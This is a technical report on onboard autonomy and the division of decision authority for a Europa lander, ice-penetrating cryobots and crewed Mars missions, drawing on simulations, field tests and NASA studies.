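successful tasks = (1 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 9

Eight tasks in a row, roughly enough to dig, analyse one sample and report the result, succeed only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the time.

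The team ran each strategy 50 times in each of three scenarios, with tasks using about as much energy as expected, 10% more or 10% less. In the standard scenario, the average value of the returned science rose with each step from the static plan to replanning. Ground recovery was far better than no recovery. The extra 10% of energy use hardly affected the value returned, because most of it arrives in large steps when a chain is complete, so a small loss of energy matters only if it prevents the lander from finishing another chain.

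The simulation's assumptions nearly guarantee the order of the four strategies. Every repair works, only the replanning strategy can find extra scientific value along the way, and each wait for the ground carries a fixed penalty. Wang and colleagues note, though, that an hour's delay on Europa might make no difference if Earth was out of view anyway, or it might push a transmission back by 42 hours. The simulation is better evidence of how repairs on board could help than of how much they would.

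*Using Flexible Execution, Replanning, and Model Parameter Updates to Address Environmental Uncertainty* (Wang, Russino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same group, suggests that the simplest kind of autonomy provides most of the benefit. Its experiment had no ground recovery and varied the energy used by each task and the value of each sample, again with 50 runs per strategy. The points have no meaning outside the simulation.

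| Strategy | Mean value | Median value |
|---|---|---|
| Static plan | 1,325 | 1,585 |
| Flexible execution | 4,195 | 3,911 |
| Flexible execution and replanning | 4,027 | 4,185 |
| Replanning with updated estimates | 4,327 | 4,372 |

The static plan needed such large safety margins that it had room for only one sample. Flexible execution removed those margins and made three samples possible, which more than tripled the mean. The most advanced strategy, which also updated its estimates of energy use and scientific value, raised the mean by only another 3%.

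Replanning made the results more consistent. With flexible execution alone, the lander often came close to the best possible result, but sometimes ran out of energy before its last transmission and lost all the data from one sample. With replanning, it detected the shortage and sent compressed data instead. Because there would be only one Europa Lander, avoiding a very bad result could matter more than a slightly higher average.

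### Complete missions in simulation

The larger prototype simulated the lander's instruments, heating, battery and radio for a whole mission. JPL used it to test MEXEC and TRACE, a program that follows a flowchart engineers draw in advance. TRACE responds to events as they happen and does not predict their later effects. Chien, de la Croix and colleagues write in *Onboard Scheduling and Execution to Address Uncertainty for a Planetary Lander* (2022) that mission staff already know this kind of flowchart, which makes TRACE easier to trust and check. MEXEC is better at decisions that depend on the future, such as whether the lander can finish digging before its next transmission, but its behaviour is harder to understand.

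The team tested both programs in 12 scenarios, including failed batteries, colder surroundings, a slower radio link and new orders from Earth. Both met most of the criteria for success. With TRACE, the lander collected six samples in the baseline scenario, where every sample was positive. It collected all nine when every sample was negative, because there was less data worth sending. When it lost much of its battery charge or its radio slowed down, it collected only two or three.

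In the baseline run, sending data used 47.7% of the energy and listening for commands used another 18.8%. The planner's chains, however, are based on the assumption that digging and sampling use the most. Russino and colleagues admit that tying every sample to its own transmission may not be the best approach if sampling takes little energy and communication takes a lot. The baseline result suggests that engineers should reconsider this choice.

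Near the end of the mission, the lander had to stop working and use its remaining energy to send data. The switch should happen when

energy left in the battery = energy needed to send all required data

In the baseline run, this happened with 34.2% of the charge left. The lander returned 7,167 megabits, which takes about 40 hours at 50 kilobits per second, the normal rate in the simulations. In the slow-link scenario, the rate fell to 5 kilobits per second partway through. Sending the baseline amount at that rate would take almost 400 hours, more than all the contact time in a 30-day mission. The lander had not planned for the slowdown and ended the mission with a lot of data still on board.

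TRACE sometimes began an activity that produced a large file just before the final switch, which left too little energy to send everything. Both programs could miss a scheduled contact with Earth because an earlier task had run too long.

MEXEC once surprised its developers by making a good decision that nobody had written a rule for. Its energy estimate was too cautious, so it began the final transmission too early. After sending everything, it detected the leftover energy, which the lander would otherwise have wasted, and went back to collecting data. But operators may also be unable to predict bad decisions. Wagner and colleagues found it hard to tell why MEXEC chose certain actions, or how a change in the scores would affect the rest of the mission.

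In two of the scenarios, people on Earth changed the plan, and the lander collected fewer samples and returned less data than in the baseline. Wagner and colleagues take this as a sign that operators can trust the software and should rarely overrule it. The evidence for that is weak. According to Russino and colleagues, the new orders in one of these scenarios limited the lander to one sample per site, so a lower total was to be expected. The simulated operators also had no special insight, whereas a real scientist might notice something in a picture that the software had missed. No scenario tested how much that would help.

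### The ground hold

The prototype lets operators hand over authority after they have watched the lander work. A setting called "ground hold" stops the lander at several points in the sampling process until people approve the next step. These hold points are like those in Airbus's design for the Earth Return Orbiter, except that operators can remove them all by turning on a second setting, "fully autonomous".

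In the reference mission, the ground supervises the first three rounds of digging and sampling. The lander samples only while Earth is in view, so people can step in fairly quickly. Once they are satisfied that it judges its surroundings correctly, they can release the hold. The division of authority is then:

| Decision | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Where to dig and which sample to take | Lander proposes, ground approves or changes | Lander |
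| When to take panoramas, record quakes and transmit | Lander | Lander |
| Scientific priorities and sampling rules | Ground | Ground |
| What to do after severe damage, such as a broken arm | Ground | Ground |

Even after the release, people can change the scores, correct the lander's estimates or send a new set of tasks.

If each approval at these points took four hours, including the signals' round trip, and each round of sampling needed three approvals, three rounds would involve 36 hours of waiting, which is most of a contact period. Waiting for approvals also conflicts with the timeline that allows only one exchange before the first hole is finished, so a real mission would have had to choose between a fast start and close supervision.

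Operators would therefore have a strong reason to release the hold early. The lander would carry the software because of its short battery life, but operators would decide when to let the software work unsupervised based on how well it handled the first few samples on the ice.

### A glacier in Alaska

In summer 2022, JPL tested a prototype lander on the Matanuska Glacier in Alaska. (JPL (2022) gives the month as July, while Wagner and colleagues give August.) Joseph Bowkett and other JPL engineers published the detailed results in 2025. The lander used cameras to choose a site, dug with a drill on its arm and collected the loosened ice with a scoop. In a complete demonstration, it dug 10 centimetres deep and collected 100 grams of material.

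The team used TRACE to give the commands in 58 sampling tests on the glacier. The tests were mainly for separate software that controls the arm. TRACE's flowcharts included responses to a stuck drill, a collapsing trench and slow progress. TRACE could also stop the digging early if the work used too much energy or the contact period was about to end.

The glacier was useful for finding practical problems because real ice is uneven and a real drill can jam for reasons that a simulation's programmers did not anticipate. But ice on Europa is at about −170°C and much harder than glacier ice in summer. Gravity there is about 13% as strong as on Earth, so a lander that pushes down with its arm can more easily lift or shift itself. The test also did not show how MEXEC, the more independent of the two programs, would manage real equipment.

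NASA has also developed two testbeds that other researchers can use. The Ocean Worlds Lander Autonomy Testbed, or OWLAT, has a real robotic arm on a moving platform that imitates how a lander would react in low gravity. OceanWATERS is a computer simulation of a lander and its icy surroundings. Researchers can replace its basic control software with their own, so they can test a planner without building a lander. OWLAT can reveal problems with forces and movement, while OceanWATERS makes it easier to repeat a full sequence of tasks under different conditions.

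### How much testing is enough

Wagner and colleagues write that autonomy for such a mission "must be demonstrated before it will be trusted with mission-critical planning". They do not believe the prototype reached that point. Their tests built some confidence in the software, but less than mission controllers would want, and it still could not explain why it had rejected other plans.

A rough calculation shows how difficult it is to prove that such software is reliable. Suppose engineers want to be 95% confident that it ruins fewer than 1 mission in 100. If they run *n* independent tests without a failure, they need

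0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

One simulated mission took more than 24 hours, so running 299 of them would take a single computer about ten months. More computers would shorten the wait, but every change to the software could require starting again. The tests would also only show that the lander works under the conditions engineers have assumed for Europa. A month of digging can go wrong in many more ways than DART's short approach to a single target.

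### Why NASA did not build the lander

The main obstacles to the Europa Lander were funding and priority, not software. Much of its political support came from John Culberson, a Texas congressman who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget. Congress funded early development, but NASA did not ask for the money to build the lander, and Culberson lost his seat in 2018. In 2022 the National Academies set out their priorities for the next decade of planetary science, ranking a Uranus orbiter and probe first among large new missions and a mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus second. They did not recommend the Europa Lander.

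There was also a good case for waiting. Europa Clipper can look for better landing areas before anyone commits money to a lander. By the time Clipper arrives, engineers will have had several more years to improve the software and the computers that run it.

The lander's history is only weak evidence that agencies avoid missions that depend on untried software. NASA did shelve a mission that plainly needed new authority to make decisions on board, but it had many other reasons to do so. It also paid for years of work on a prototype of the software before anyone had approved the mission.

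### More time at Enceladus

Enceladus sprays water vapour and ice grains from its ocean into space through cracks near its south pole. Some of the grains fall back as fresh snow, which a lander could collect with little or no digging. Radiation is also far weaker on the surface of Enceladus than at Europa.

The Enceladus Orbilander, a concept from the Applied Physics Laboratory, would use one spacecraft as both orbiter and lander. It would study the moon from orbit for about a year and a half, then land and run on nuclear power for about two years. Signals take longer to make the round trip than at Europa, but the lander would have much more time. A one-day exchange with Earth would use 0.14% of the two-year surface mission, compared with more than 3% of a 30-day mission on Europa.

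The Orbilander would therefore need much more autonomy during landing than afterwards. It would have to steer and avoid hazards by itself on the way down, though it could head for a site that people had already studied in detailed pictures, unlike Dragonfly on its first flight. After landing, scientists could discuss each result before choosing the next experiment. An onboard planner might save them some work and use the instruments more efficiently, as one does on Perseverance, but the mission could work without it.

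Gravity on Enceladus is so weak that a 500-kilogram lander would press on the ground with only about 57 newtons, roughly the weight of 6 kilograms on Earth. Even a gentle push from its arm could move it. The lander would need to detect the movement and stop the arm at once, but it could then wait for advice from Earth.

ESA is also planning a mission to Enceladus. In 2024 an expert committee recommended the moon as the target for the agency's next large science mission, with a launch in the early 2040s. The concept includes an orbiter that would fly through the plumes and a lander near the south pole. The orbiter could photograph landing sites and relay data, support that the Europa Lander mission could not rely on.

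The power supply mostly determines how much this lander must decide on board. Sunlight at Saturn is about 1% as strong as at Earth, and ESA has never flown a nuclear generator of its own. A battery-powered lander would have the same problem as the Europa lander, but fresh snow and a relay overhead would simplify its work, so a prepared timetable with flexible execution might be enough. With a long-lasting power source, people on Earth could make nearly all the scientific decisions.

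## Probes that descend through ice into buried oceans

A lander on Europa or Enceladus can sample only the top of the ice. Europa's ocean probably lies 10 to 30 kilometres further down, and the leading way to reach it is a cryobot, a long, thin probe that melts or cuts its way through. A typical design sinks about half a metre per hour. That is slow enough for people on Earth to make most of the decisions, as long as signals can get through the ice. But the link could break at any time, and robots that swim away from the probe would often be out of contact.

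### Heat and speed

A melting probe presses its hot nose against the ice. Meltwater flows up around the sides and freezes again behind it. Schüller and Kowalski (2018), in *Melting probe technology for subsurface exploration of extraterrestrial ice*, give the minimum heat this takes:

heating power = speed × cross-section × ice density × (heat to warm 1 kg + heat to melt 1 kg)

Near Europa's surface the ice is at about −173°C, and warming and melting one kilogram takes about 590,000 joules. A probe 20 centimetres wide has a cross-section of 0.0314 square metres. NASA's *Digging Deeper to Find Life on Ocean Worlds* puts the necessary heat source at about 10 kilowatts, which gives

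speed = 10,000 / (0.0314 × 928 × 590,000) ≈ 0.00058 m/s ≈ 50 m per day

At that rate the probe would pass through 15 kilometres of ice in ten months. A real probe would be slower, because it also has to heat its sides to avoid freezing in place. JPL engineers estimated in 2021 that in the coldest ice this can take 80–90% of the probe's heat, which would cut its speed to 5 or 10 metres per day. The probe would speed up as the ice gets warmer with depth.

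Most designs therefore allow years for the descent. Cwik (2017), in *Going to the Water*, assumes about two years for 10 kilometres. The abstract of *PRIME* (2022), a JPL cryobot concept, gives two to six years, depending on the thickness of the ice. *Vertical Entry Robot for Navigating Europa (VERNE)*, by Bryson, Nassif and colleagues (2020), describes a probe meant to cover 15 kilometres in three years. VERNE would add rotating blades to its hot nose, since heat alone cannot get through rock or layers of salt. However, its drill would need an average of 470 watts of electricity and its three nuclear generators would supply only 300, so the design would need more power to descend in three years.

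A more powerful probe needs more plutonium, and according to JPL, a 10-kilowatt source would use over 12 years of American production at the target rate. The same engineers proposed a probe that would repeatedly freeze into the ice. About every ten minutes, it would flash-heat its skin for a few hundredths of a second and drop several centimetres into water that its nose had already melted. They calculated that it could descend about 7 kilometres per year on 4 kilowatts, but they only modelled it.

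Weak gravity is a further problem on Enceladus, where a 25-kilogram probe in meltwater would press on the ice with a force of only 1.4 newtons, compared with 18 on Europa. Schüller and Kowalski found that the probe would melt its way down more slowly on Enceladus than on Europa, even though the ice is warmer, because a thicker film of water would separate the nose from the ice. A screw on the nose could pull the probe down.

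### Tethers and relay pucks

The best link to the surface is a fibre-optic cable. The probe carries the spool and unwinds the cable as it sinks, so the cable freezes into the ice instead of sliding through it. Singh, McCarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Surviving in Ocean Worlds*, tested one cable that weighs 0.6 kilograms per kilometre and a reinforced one that weighs 3.6. A 15-kilometre length would weigh 9 kilograms with the first cable and 54 with the second.

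Jupiter's tides flex the ice and may make it slip along cracks, which could damage the cables. To imitate this, Singh and colleagues froze each cable into a row of three ice blocks and pushed the middle block past the others. NASA's *Sending Signals Through the Ice on Ocean Worlds* reports that the cables withstood stresses of up to 1.5 megapascals, about 15 times Earth's sea-level air pressure, and carried signals throughout. In the coldest ice, though, the outer jackets were damaged and the fibres stretched.

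These results are encouraging, but each test used only about 12 centimetres of embedded cable, and none ran for years. Singh and colleagues mention a cable in a Greenland glacier that failed after about six weeks, possibly because of changing temperatures.

Most designs therefore add relay pucks, small transmitters that the probe leaves behind in the ice. VERNE would carry 16 that communicate by sound. They would also connect to the cable, so only the pucks on either side of a break would need to use sound. Their batteries are the main limit. Bryson and colleagues calculate that the pucks could return 5.1 gigabits after a break, and they want at least 0.2 gigabits per day:

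5.1 / 0.2 ≈ 25 days

If the cable broke after one year, VERNE would have to spread 25 days' worth of data over the remaining two years of the descent. That is about 7 megabits per day, less than one 10-megabit picture. So even with a working backup, the probe's software would have to choose which results to send.

Radio works well in cold, dry ice, but salt and liquid water absorb it. Craft (2024), in *Developments on Sending STI on Ocean Worlds*, limits a chain of radio relays to the top 10 kilometres for this reason. For the warm ice below, Wornell, Cheng and Divsalar (2024), in *Magneto-Inductive Communication for Subsurface Exploration of Europa*, propose coils that signal through changing magnetic fields. The received power falls with the sixth power of distance, so even large improvements add little range. Their test link worked without errors over 20 metres of air, and they hope to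 make the system 10,000 times more sensitive overall:

20 m × 10,000^(1/6) ≈ 93 m

| Link | Range | Data rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | The whole descent | Highest of the four | Moving ice may break it |
| Radio pucks | About 2 km each in Cwik's design | Depends on ice temperature | Salt and water absorb the signal |
| Acoustic pucks | 900 m each in VERNE's design | 10 kilobits per second | Limited battery energy |
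| Magnetic coils | About 100 m, predicted | 10–100 bits per second | Very short range |

At 100 bits per second, a 10-megabit picture would take 28 hours to send. Whichever link the probe uses, a lander on the surface must then pass the data to Earth, directly or through a relay orbiter.

### What can wait during the descent

VERNE's average speed would be

15,000 m / 1,096 days ≈ 13.7 m per day ≈ 0.57 m per hour

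The 4.5-metre probe would sink 86 centimetres during a signal's 90-minute round trip, and 24 metres during the 42 hours when Earth is below Europa's horizon. Whether people on Earth can steer it around a rock therefore depends mostly on how far ahead the probe can detect one.

The table estimates the time available for each decision at this speed.

| Decision | Time available | Who could make it |
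|---|---|---|
| Steering around a rock or void 30 m ahead | About 2 days | Ground |
| Steering around one 1 m ahead | Less than 2 hours | Probe |
| Responding to a stall | Until the meltwater freezes | Probe |
| Choosing samples at planned stops, 250 m apart | About 18 days between stops | Ground |
| Sampling an unexpected layer 1 m thick | Less than 2 hours | Probe |
| Anchoring 10 m above the ocean | About 18 hours | Ground, if Earth is in view |

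A probe could steer by heating one side of its nose more than the other or by aiming its water jets. NASA reports that engineers have demonstrated steering and a sensor that maps the ice ahead, but not yet together in one probe.

If the probe stalls, it needs to respond quickly, but the response can be simple, such as sending more heat to its walls. A missed sample is harder to correct because the probe cannot climb back to a layer it has passed. Software could stop the descent when the water's saltiness changes suddenly, then let scientists decide how much of the sample to analyse. The VERNE probe could slow down by stopping its drill and routing heat away from its nose, although its nuclear generators would keep producing heat.

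At a 2023 workshop, NASA and nearly 40 researchers discussed autonomy but did not list it among the major risks for a cryobot. That seems reasonable for the descent as long as the communication link works. If the link broke completely, safe mode would be useless because nobody could repair a cable inside Europa and the probe would wait forever for instructions. The probe would need to be authorized in advance to continue alone, even if it never had to do so.

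### Anchoring above the ocean

VERNE has to anchor itself before it melts through the bottom of the ice, or the whole probe could drop into the water. Cwik expects Europa Clipper's radar to measure ice 30 kilometres deep to within about 100 metres either way. At VERNE's average speed, that leaves a two-week window in which it could reach the bottom, so engineers cannot schedule the anchoring far ahead and the probe must detect the boundary itself.

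VERNE would melt two spikes sideways into the ice to hold its rear section in place. The front section would then lower itself as far as 100 metres into the ocean on a reinforced cable and winch itself up and down to take measurements. The anchored section would maintain the link to the surface.

At the end of the mission, operators could cut this cable. The front section would sink and keep sending results by sound until it was out of range. Bryson and colleagues leave this irreversible step to people, who would have plenty of time to decide while the front section hung safely from its anchor.

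### Swimming out of range

Other designs release small robots into the ocean. NASA's *SWIM Exploring a Subsurface Ocean (Illustration)* shows the SWIM (Sensing With Independent Micro-Swimmers) concept, in which about four dozen phone-sized robots would travel inside the PRIME cryobot. JPL's *Cryobot for Ocean Worlds Exploration (Illustration)* (2022) shows PRIME still connected to the lander by its cable while the robots explore.

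A robot that swims beyond the range of its link has to save enough energy to come back. Suppose its battery lasts for a time *T*, it swims at speed *v*, and a current of speed *u* carries it away from the cryobot. It must turn around after

turning time = T × (v − u) / 2v

In still water, the robot can swim outward for half its battery life. If a current half as fast as the robot is carrying it outward, it must turn back after a quarter. People can write this rule in advance, but the robot has to measure the current and apply the rule. A robot that finds something interesting just before its turning time also has to choose between another measurement and a safe return.

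TRIPLE, a German project, uses a single underwater vehicle that returns to recharge at a docking station in the probe that melts through the ice. The science news service idw listed a test in a Greenland fjord for April 2026 and one beneath Antarctica's Ekström Ice Shelf for spring 2027. The team hopes to reach depths of up to 4,000 metres at Dome C, on the Antarctic plateau, by the end of the decade.

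### Tests on glaciers and in a pool

TRIPLE's melting probe, IceCraft, has descended into the Ekström Ice Shelf twice. *TRIPLE-IceCraft on the Ekström Ice Shelf*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports a depth of 25 metres in February 2023. *Melting Performance Telemetry of the TRIPLE-IceCraft Melting Probe* reports 53 metres in the 2023–24 season. The deeper descent covered about 0.35% of VERNE's planned 15 kilometres, in much warmer ice than VERNE would encounter.

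JPL's EELS, a snake-like robot, would climb down into the open cracks on Enceladus instead of melting through the ice, pushing against the walls and moving with rotating screws. *2023 EELS Field Tests at Athabasca Glacier as an Icy Moon Analogue* (Paton, Rieber and colleagues, 2024) describes a 20-day expedition in Canada that involved more than 40 people and left nine full days and two half-days for tests. One prototype crawled over the surface and another climbed in vertical shafts, both with cables for power and communication.

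| Test | Depth or distance | What the machine did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| IceCraft, 2023–24 | 53 m down | Melted ice and unwound its cable at a controlled tension | Anchored the cable to a crane |
| EELS surface robot, 2023 | About 10 m down a slope | Scanned the ground and planned its path | Managed the cable and steered the robot back out |
| EELS climbing robot, 2023 | About 1.5 m down a shaft, on two days | Gripped the walls and kept itself upright | Lowered it into position and commanded the descent |
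| SWIM sensor, Alaska, 2023 | 50 m down a borehole | Measured pressure and conductivity | Lowered the sensor's capsule |
| SWIM prototype, 2024 | Laps of a swimming pool | Followed a course and corrected its own errors | Attached a fishing line in case it needed rescue |

The climbing robot's best descent was only partly autonomous. Its software adjusted the force on each screw as the shaft changed shape, so operators did not have to position its arms. But its lidar only recorded data, and the robot did not use the software that could have planned a route. On earlier days, the robot had climbed 2 to 5 centimetres before sliding back down. The surface robot detected the steep edge of a pool and stopped, but needed human help to find a way around.

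These tests demonstrate automatic reactions and short-range navigation. None of them required a machine to choose scientific samples, recognise an ocean or cope with the permanent loss of its communication link.

Ocean scientists have more experience with vehicles that travel under ice without a cable. In 2022 a Swedish vehicle called Ran covered more than 1,000 kilometres beneath Antarctica's Dotson Ice Shelf over 27 days, following preprogrammed routes and returning to open water after each dive. In January 2024 it went back under the same ice shelf and did not return. Its operators had accepted the risk of losing it on every dive, because they could not follow it or call it back.

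Losing a cryobot would be much worse than losing Ran, because it would take years to replace and the replacement would need years more to reach the ocean. Individual SWIM robots would be easier to risk, since losing one of four dozen would remove only about 2% of the swimmers. Operators could therefore let a few explore far from the cryobot before trusting the software with the rest.

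## Crewed Mars missions: moving decisions from mission control to the crew

A crew on the way to Mars will face the same communication delay as a rover, but it cannot respond to every serious fault by shutting down the spacecraft and waiting for Earth, because people need air, cooling and cabin pressure all the time. On every crewed flight so far, mission control has been close enough to handle most urgent problems. On a Mars flight, astronauts and onboard software would make many of those decisions. Space agencies already trust astronauts with a spacecraft, but it is harder to know whether four of them can do the work of a control room of more than 80 specialists.

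### What mission control does for a crew

The International Space Station orbits about 400 kilometres up and is in almost constant contact with Earth. *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)* (Valinia, Allen and colleagues, 2022) examines how much the station's crew depends on that contact. It is a study for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which reviews the agency's riskiest projects.

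The station's sensors produce about 300,000 readings every 10 seconds, and about 30,000 of them go to the ground. More than 60 flight controllers monitor these around the clock, providing about 1,440 hours of expert attention per day. A crew of four could provide only 64 hours per day, even if they spent all their waking time monitoring.

Controllers also send nearly all of the station's commands. When something breaks, engineers in a second room diagram the possible causes as the branches of a fault tree and rule them out one at a time. Planners write each astronaut's timetable. Other specialists monitor difficult procedures as the crew carries them out, and doctors called flight surgeons advise on illness and injury. A flight director weighs this information and decides. The station's code of conduct puts the commander under the flight director but lets the commander change the crew's routine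 to deal with an emergency.

Vera, McTigue and colleagues (2022), in *NASA Engineering and Safety Center 2021 Study*, list these roles in the order that mission control loses them as communication delay grows. The delays they give are rough estimates and seem to be round-trip times.

| Delay | What moves to the crew | Example |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | Piloting | Apollo 11's landing on the Moon |
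| 5–10 seconds | Complex tasks without live guidance | An ultrasound scan, or assembly work on a spacewalk |
| 1–5 minutes | Time-critical decisions | Restarting a vital system that has shut down |
| About 10 minutes | Managing the state of the whole vehicle | Tracing a dangerous fault of unknown cause |

Mission control can keep making the decisions that allow time for an exchange of messages. Planners on Earth could still write the next day's timetable, and a flight surgeon could still advise on a rash. They could do little to help if an astronaut were choking or the timetable stopped working partway through the day.

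As a crew travels toward Mars, the communication delay soon rules out normal conversation with mission control. When Apollo 15 had an engine problem, the crew and the ground exchanged more than 75 messages in about an hour. With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, a question and its answer would take 40 minutes, so an hour would allow only one such exchange.

Mission control would lose its roles gradually as the communication delay grows. If a ship moves away from Earth at 3.5 kilometres per second, the round-trip delay reaches 10 seconds after about five days and one minute after about a month. Chappell, Chai and Rucker (2024) point out in *Mars Communications Disruption and Delay* that how the delay grows after that depends on the route. The route also determines when the Sun interferes with the signal. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* calculates those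 times for both the ship and Mars. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, expects gaps in contact of up to two weeks.

Valinia and colleagues report that the link from Mars carries about a fiftieth as much data as the one from the space station, and that a crew would probably need at least the station's rate. Lasers and high relay orbiters could provide that rate, but they would not shorten the signal delay.

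### How often a crew would have to act alone

To estimate how often a Mars crew might face a serious failure, Valinia and colleagues looked at NASA's records of past failures. They counted 67 high-priority anomalies on the International Space Station from 2002 to 2019 (Vera and colleagues count 68). Thirty-three of the 67 were failures in the station's systems that needed urgent diagnosis because they affected a critical system, used up something essential or had no existing procedure. The 11 crewed Apollo flights had 362 anomalies, 35 of them urgent and significant.

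Vera and colleagues report that the station averaged 1.7 urgent failures per year. But new equipment fails more often, and the rate was three or four per year in the station's first six years. Those years account for roughly 18 to 24 of the 33 urgent failures, which leaves about one per year afterwards. Valinia and colleagues argue that a Mars mission of two to three years would take place entirely in this early period, so its crew should expect something like the higher rate. They estimate a more than 50% chance of at least one serious problem of uncertain origin during the flight to Mars, and call this estimate conservative.

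A simple model can check that figure. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, then

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

For a nine-month flight to Mars and a total mission of two and a half years, this gives:

| Urgent failures per year | Chance of at least one on the way to Mars | Average number in the whole mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (later years of the station) | 53% | 2.5 |
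| 1.7 (station average) | 72% | 4.3 |
| 3.5 (early years of the station) | 93% | 8.8 |

Even the lowest rate gives slightly more than 50%, so the study's claim looks sound if a Mars ship resembles the station. That resemblance is doubtful, because the station is much larger than any likely Mars ship and astronauts were still assembling it during its troubled early years. NASA could also run a new ship near Earth for a year and fix its first faults before sending it to Mars.

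Other differences could make urgent incidents more frequent on a Mars mission. The mission may need a new transit ship, lander, habitat and ascent vehicle. A fault that is minor on the station because a cargo ship can bring a replacement might be urgent without resupply. The rate can also vary widely. Apollo had 35 urgent incidents in about 104 days of flight, or one every three days. At that rate, a Mars crew would face about 300.

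These numbers also do not measure exactly how often a crew would have to act alone. With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, the crew would be on its own for at least the first 40 minutes of every failure, but some failures do little harm in that time. However, the station averages 29 alarms per year of a class that calls for immediate action by the crew or the ground, which would mean about 70 in two and a half years. Most alarms probably have a known response, but the crew would have to recognise each one and choose that response without help.

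A reasonable estimate is therefore a handful of serious, unexplained failures per mission, and dozens of alarms that need a quick but familiar response. Past missions are too few and too different from a crewed Mars mission to support a more precise estimate.

### A cooling failure with a 20-minute delay

Valinia and colleagues also studied two failures, a cooling failure in 2013 and a breakdown of the station's oxygen generator in 2010. They reconstructed who did what from more than 90 documents on the first and more than 75 on the second, then imagined the same events on a ship on its way to Mars. For each failure, a flight controller who had worked on it helped them check that the new timeline was realistic. They published only the cooling timeline because some of the data on the oxygen generator are sensitive.

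The International Space Station has two external loops of ammonia that carry away heat. In December 2013 one became too cold, and fault protection stopped its pump. Without cooling, electrical equipment could overheat. But if the loop stayed too cold, water in a heat exchanger could freeze, break the barrier between the water and the ammonia, and let toxic ammonia into the cabin.

Controllers told the astronauts to continue their normal day. The ground team restarted the pump, decided which equipment to switch off and moved other equipment to the second loop. Near Mars, the crew would have to do this work. The table uses the scenario's assumptions, including that controllers have 15 minutes to study the problem before they reply.

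| Minutes after the first alarm | On the ship | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software detects the cold loop and stops the pump. Six alarms sound within a minute. | Nobody knows. |
| 1–20 | The crew works out that a cooling loop has stopped and decides to restart it. One astronaut carries out the procedure and another helps. The other two monitor temperatures and choose what to switch off. | Nobody knows. |
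| 20 | The crew keeps working. By minute 30, more than 30 alarms have sounded. | The first alarm arrives, and controllers begin their diagnosis. |
| 35 | The crew judges whether the restart has worked. | Controllers send their first advice. |
| 55 | The advice arrives. The crew decides whether it still applies and acts. | Controllers see the ship as it was at minute 35. |
| 75 | The crew continues its own tests. | The result of the advice arrives. |

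Vera and colleagues describe the first advice as about 55 minutes out of date, since it responds to the first alarm. If controllers also use the newest data they have at minute 35, that data is 40 minutes old when the advice arrives. Controllers also cannot safely operate the ship themselves, because a command to close a valve, for example, might arrive after the crew had opened it for a good reason.

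Following the procedure would not have been enough, because restarting the pump in 2013 made the loop even colder. The procedure called for a valve setting that would make all the ammonia bypass the cold radiators. This should have warmed the loop, but the valve was off by 30 degrees and could not reach that setting. No sensor measured the valve's position directly. The software calculated it from the flow, so to find the fault, a crew would have had to doubt its own display while alarms were still sounding. Controllers started testing the valve within 90 minutes, by which time a Mars crew would have received only one round of advice.

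After the first hours, the delay would matter much less. Ground teams spent a week trying to recover the valve before deciding on a spacewalk to replace the whole pump module. The full effort took 14 days, with people on Earth working in four shifts a day. That is long enough for more than 350 exchanges with Mars at 55 minutes each. The crew would have to stabilise the ship, but engineers on Earth could still do most of the slow work of diagnosing the fault.

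The scenario optimistically assumes that the ship sends data constantly, that the crew completes the restart without asking for help, and that the outcome is successful. A failure during a contact gap, or while most of the crew was asleep, would be much harder to handle.

### Dividing authority between crew, software and ground

Valinia and colleagues want software to do more of the watching, crews to lead urgent problem-solving and the ground to contribute analysis at a slower pace. Together with proposals for scheduling and medical care, this suggests roughly the following division:

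| Decision | Space station | Mars mission |
|---|---|---|
| Mission goals and priorities | Ground | Ground |
| The order of a day's work | Ground | Crew, within limits set by the ground |
| Detecting unusual readings | Ground and software | Software and crew |
| First response to a failure | Ground and fault protection | Crew and fault protection |
| Finding an unknown cause | Ground | Crew at first, then both |
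| Emergency medical care | Crew, guided by a flight surgeon | Crew, with advice from software |
| Repairs and treatment that can wait | Ground advises | Ground advises, with a delay |

**Scheduling** is probably the easiest of these to hand over. Mission control could send a list of tasks with their priorities, time and power needs, and required order. The crew would arrange them, and software would warn of conflicts, such as two experiments that need the same equipment. NASA's Playbook software already works much like this. Mission control could review the day afterwards. Perseverance's planner works similarly, except that software chooses the times.

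Crews could take over their own scheduling, since a bad schedule usually wastes only an afternoon and astronauts know better than planners how tired they are. Karasinski (2025) cites a simulated Mars mission in which crews liked having more freedom to plan, but the communication delay began at the same time and may have affected their answers.

**Fault diagnosis** is harder because engineers on the ground know more than the crew about how each part was built and how it has failed before. The crew needs that history alongside the live readings. In 2007, a corner of a thermal blanket came loose on the space shuttle Atlantis, and engineers took nearly 24 hours to determine what was underneath it. Valinia and colleagues suggest that a future ship could show the crew a sensor reading together with the relevant drawings and known hazards.

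Merging the records is mainly an organisational problem. The shuttle programme had about 50 separate systems for reporting problems, each with its own terms, so patterns across them were hard to see. NASA's later Constellation programme tried to merge such records, but its cancellation stopped or delayed much of that work.

Onboard software could diagnose faults by comparing readings with fixed limits, with patterns learned from earlier data, or with a detailed simulation of the ship known as a digital twin. Fixed limits are simple, but one broken valve may trigger 30 alarms. Learned patterns can reveal a slow change that no fixed limit would catch, but they work best for faults that resemble past ones. The software can use a digital twin to test possible causes, as long as the twin matches the ship as built.

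The medical support a crew needs depends on how urgent the problem is. For most illnesses, the crew can send test results to a specialist and wait an hour for an opinion. For severe bleeding or a heart problem, it would need medical training, clear instructions and equipment that a non-specialist can use. A doctor in the crew might also help, but the doctor could be the one who needs treatment.

Language models could help crews with technical and medical questions. In 2025, Meta and Booz Allen Hamilton put a version of Meta's Llama model on a computer aboard the International Space Station so that astronauts could search technical documents without a link to Earth. The same year, Google and NASA presented a medical assistant for crews. Three physicians, one of them an astronaut, judged its diagnosis and treatment plan 88% likely to be correct for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74%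 for pain in the side. The test covered only three cases, and language models have improved a lot since. Both systems only give advice, which makes them easier to introduce than software that can operate equipment such as valves.

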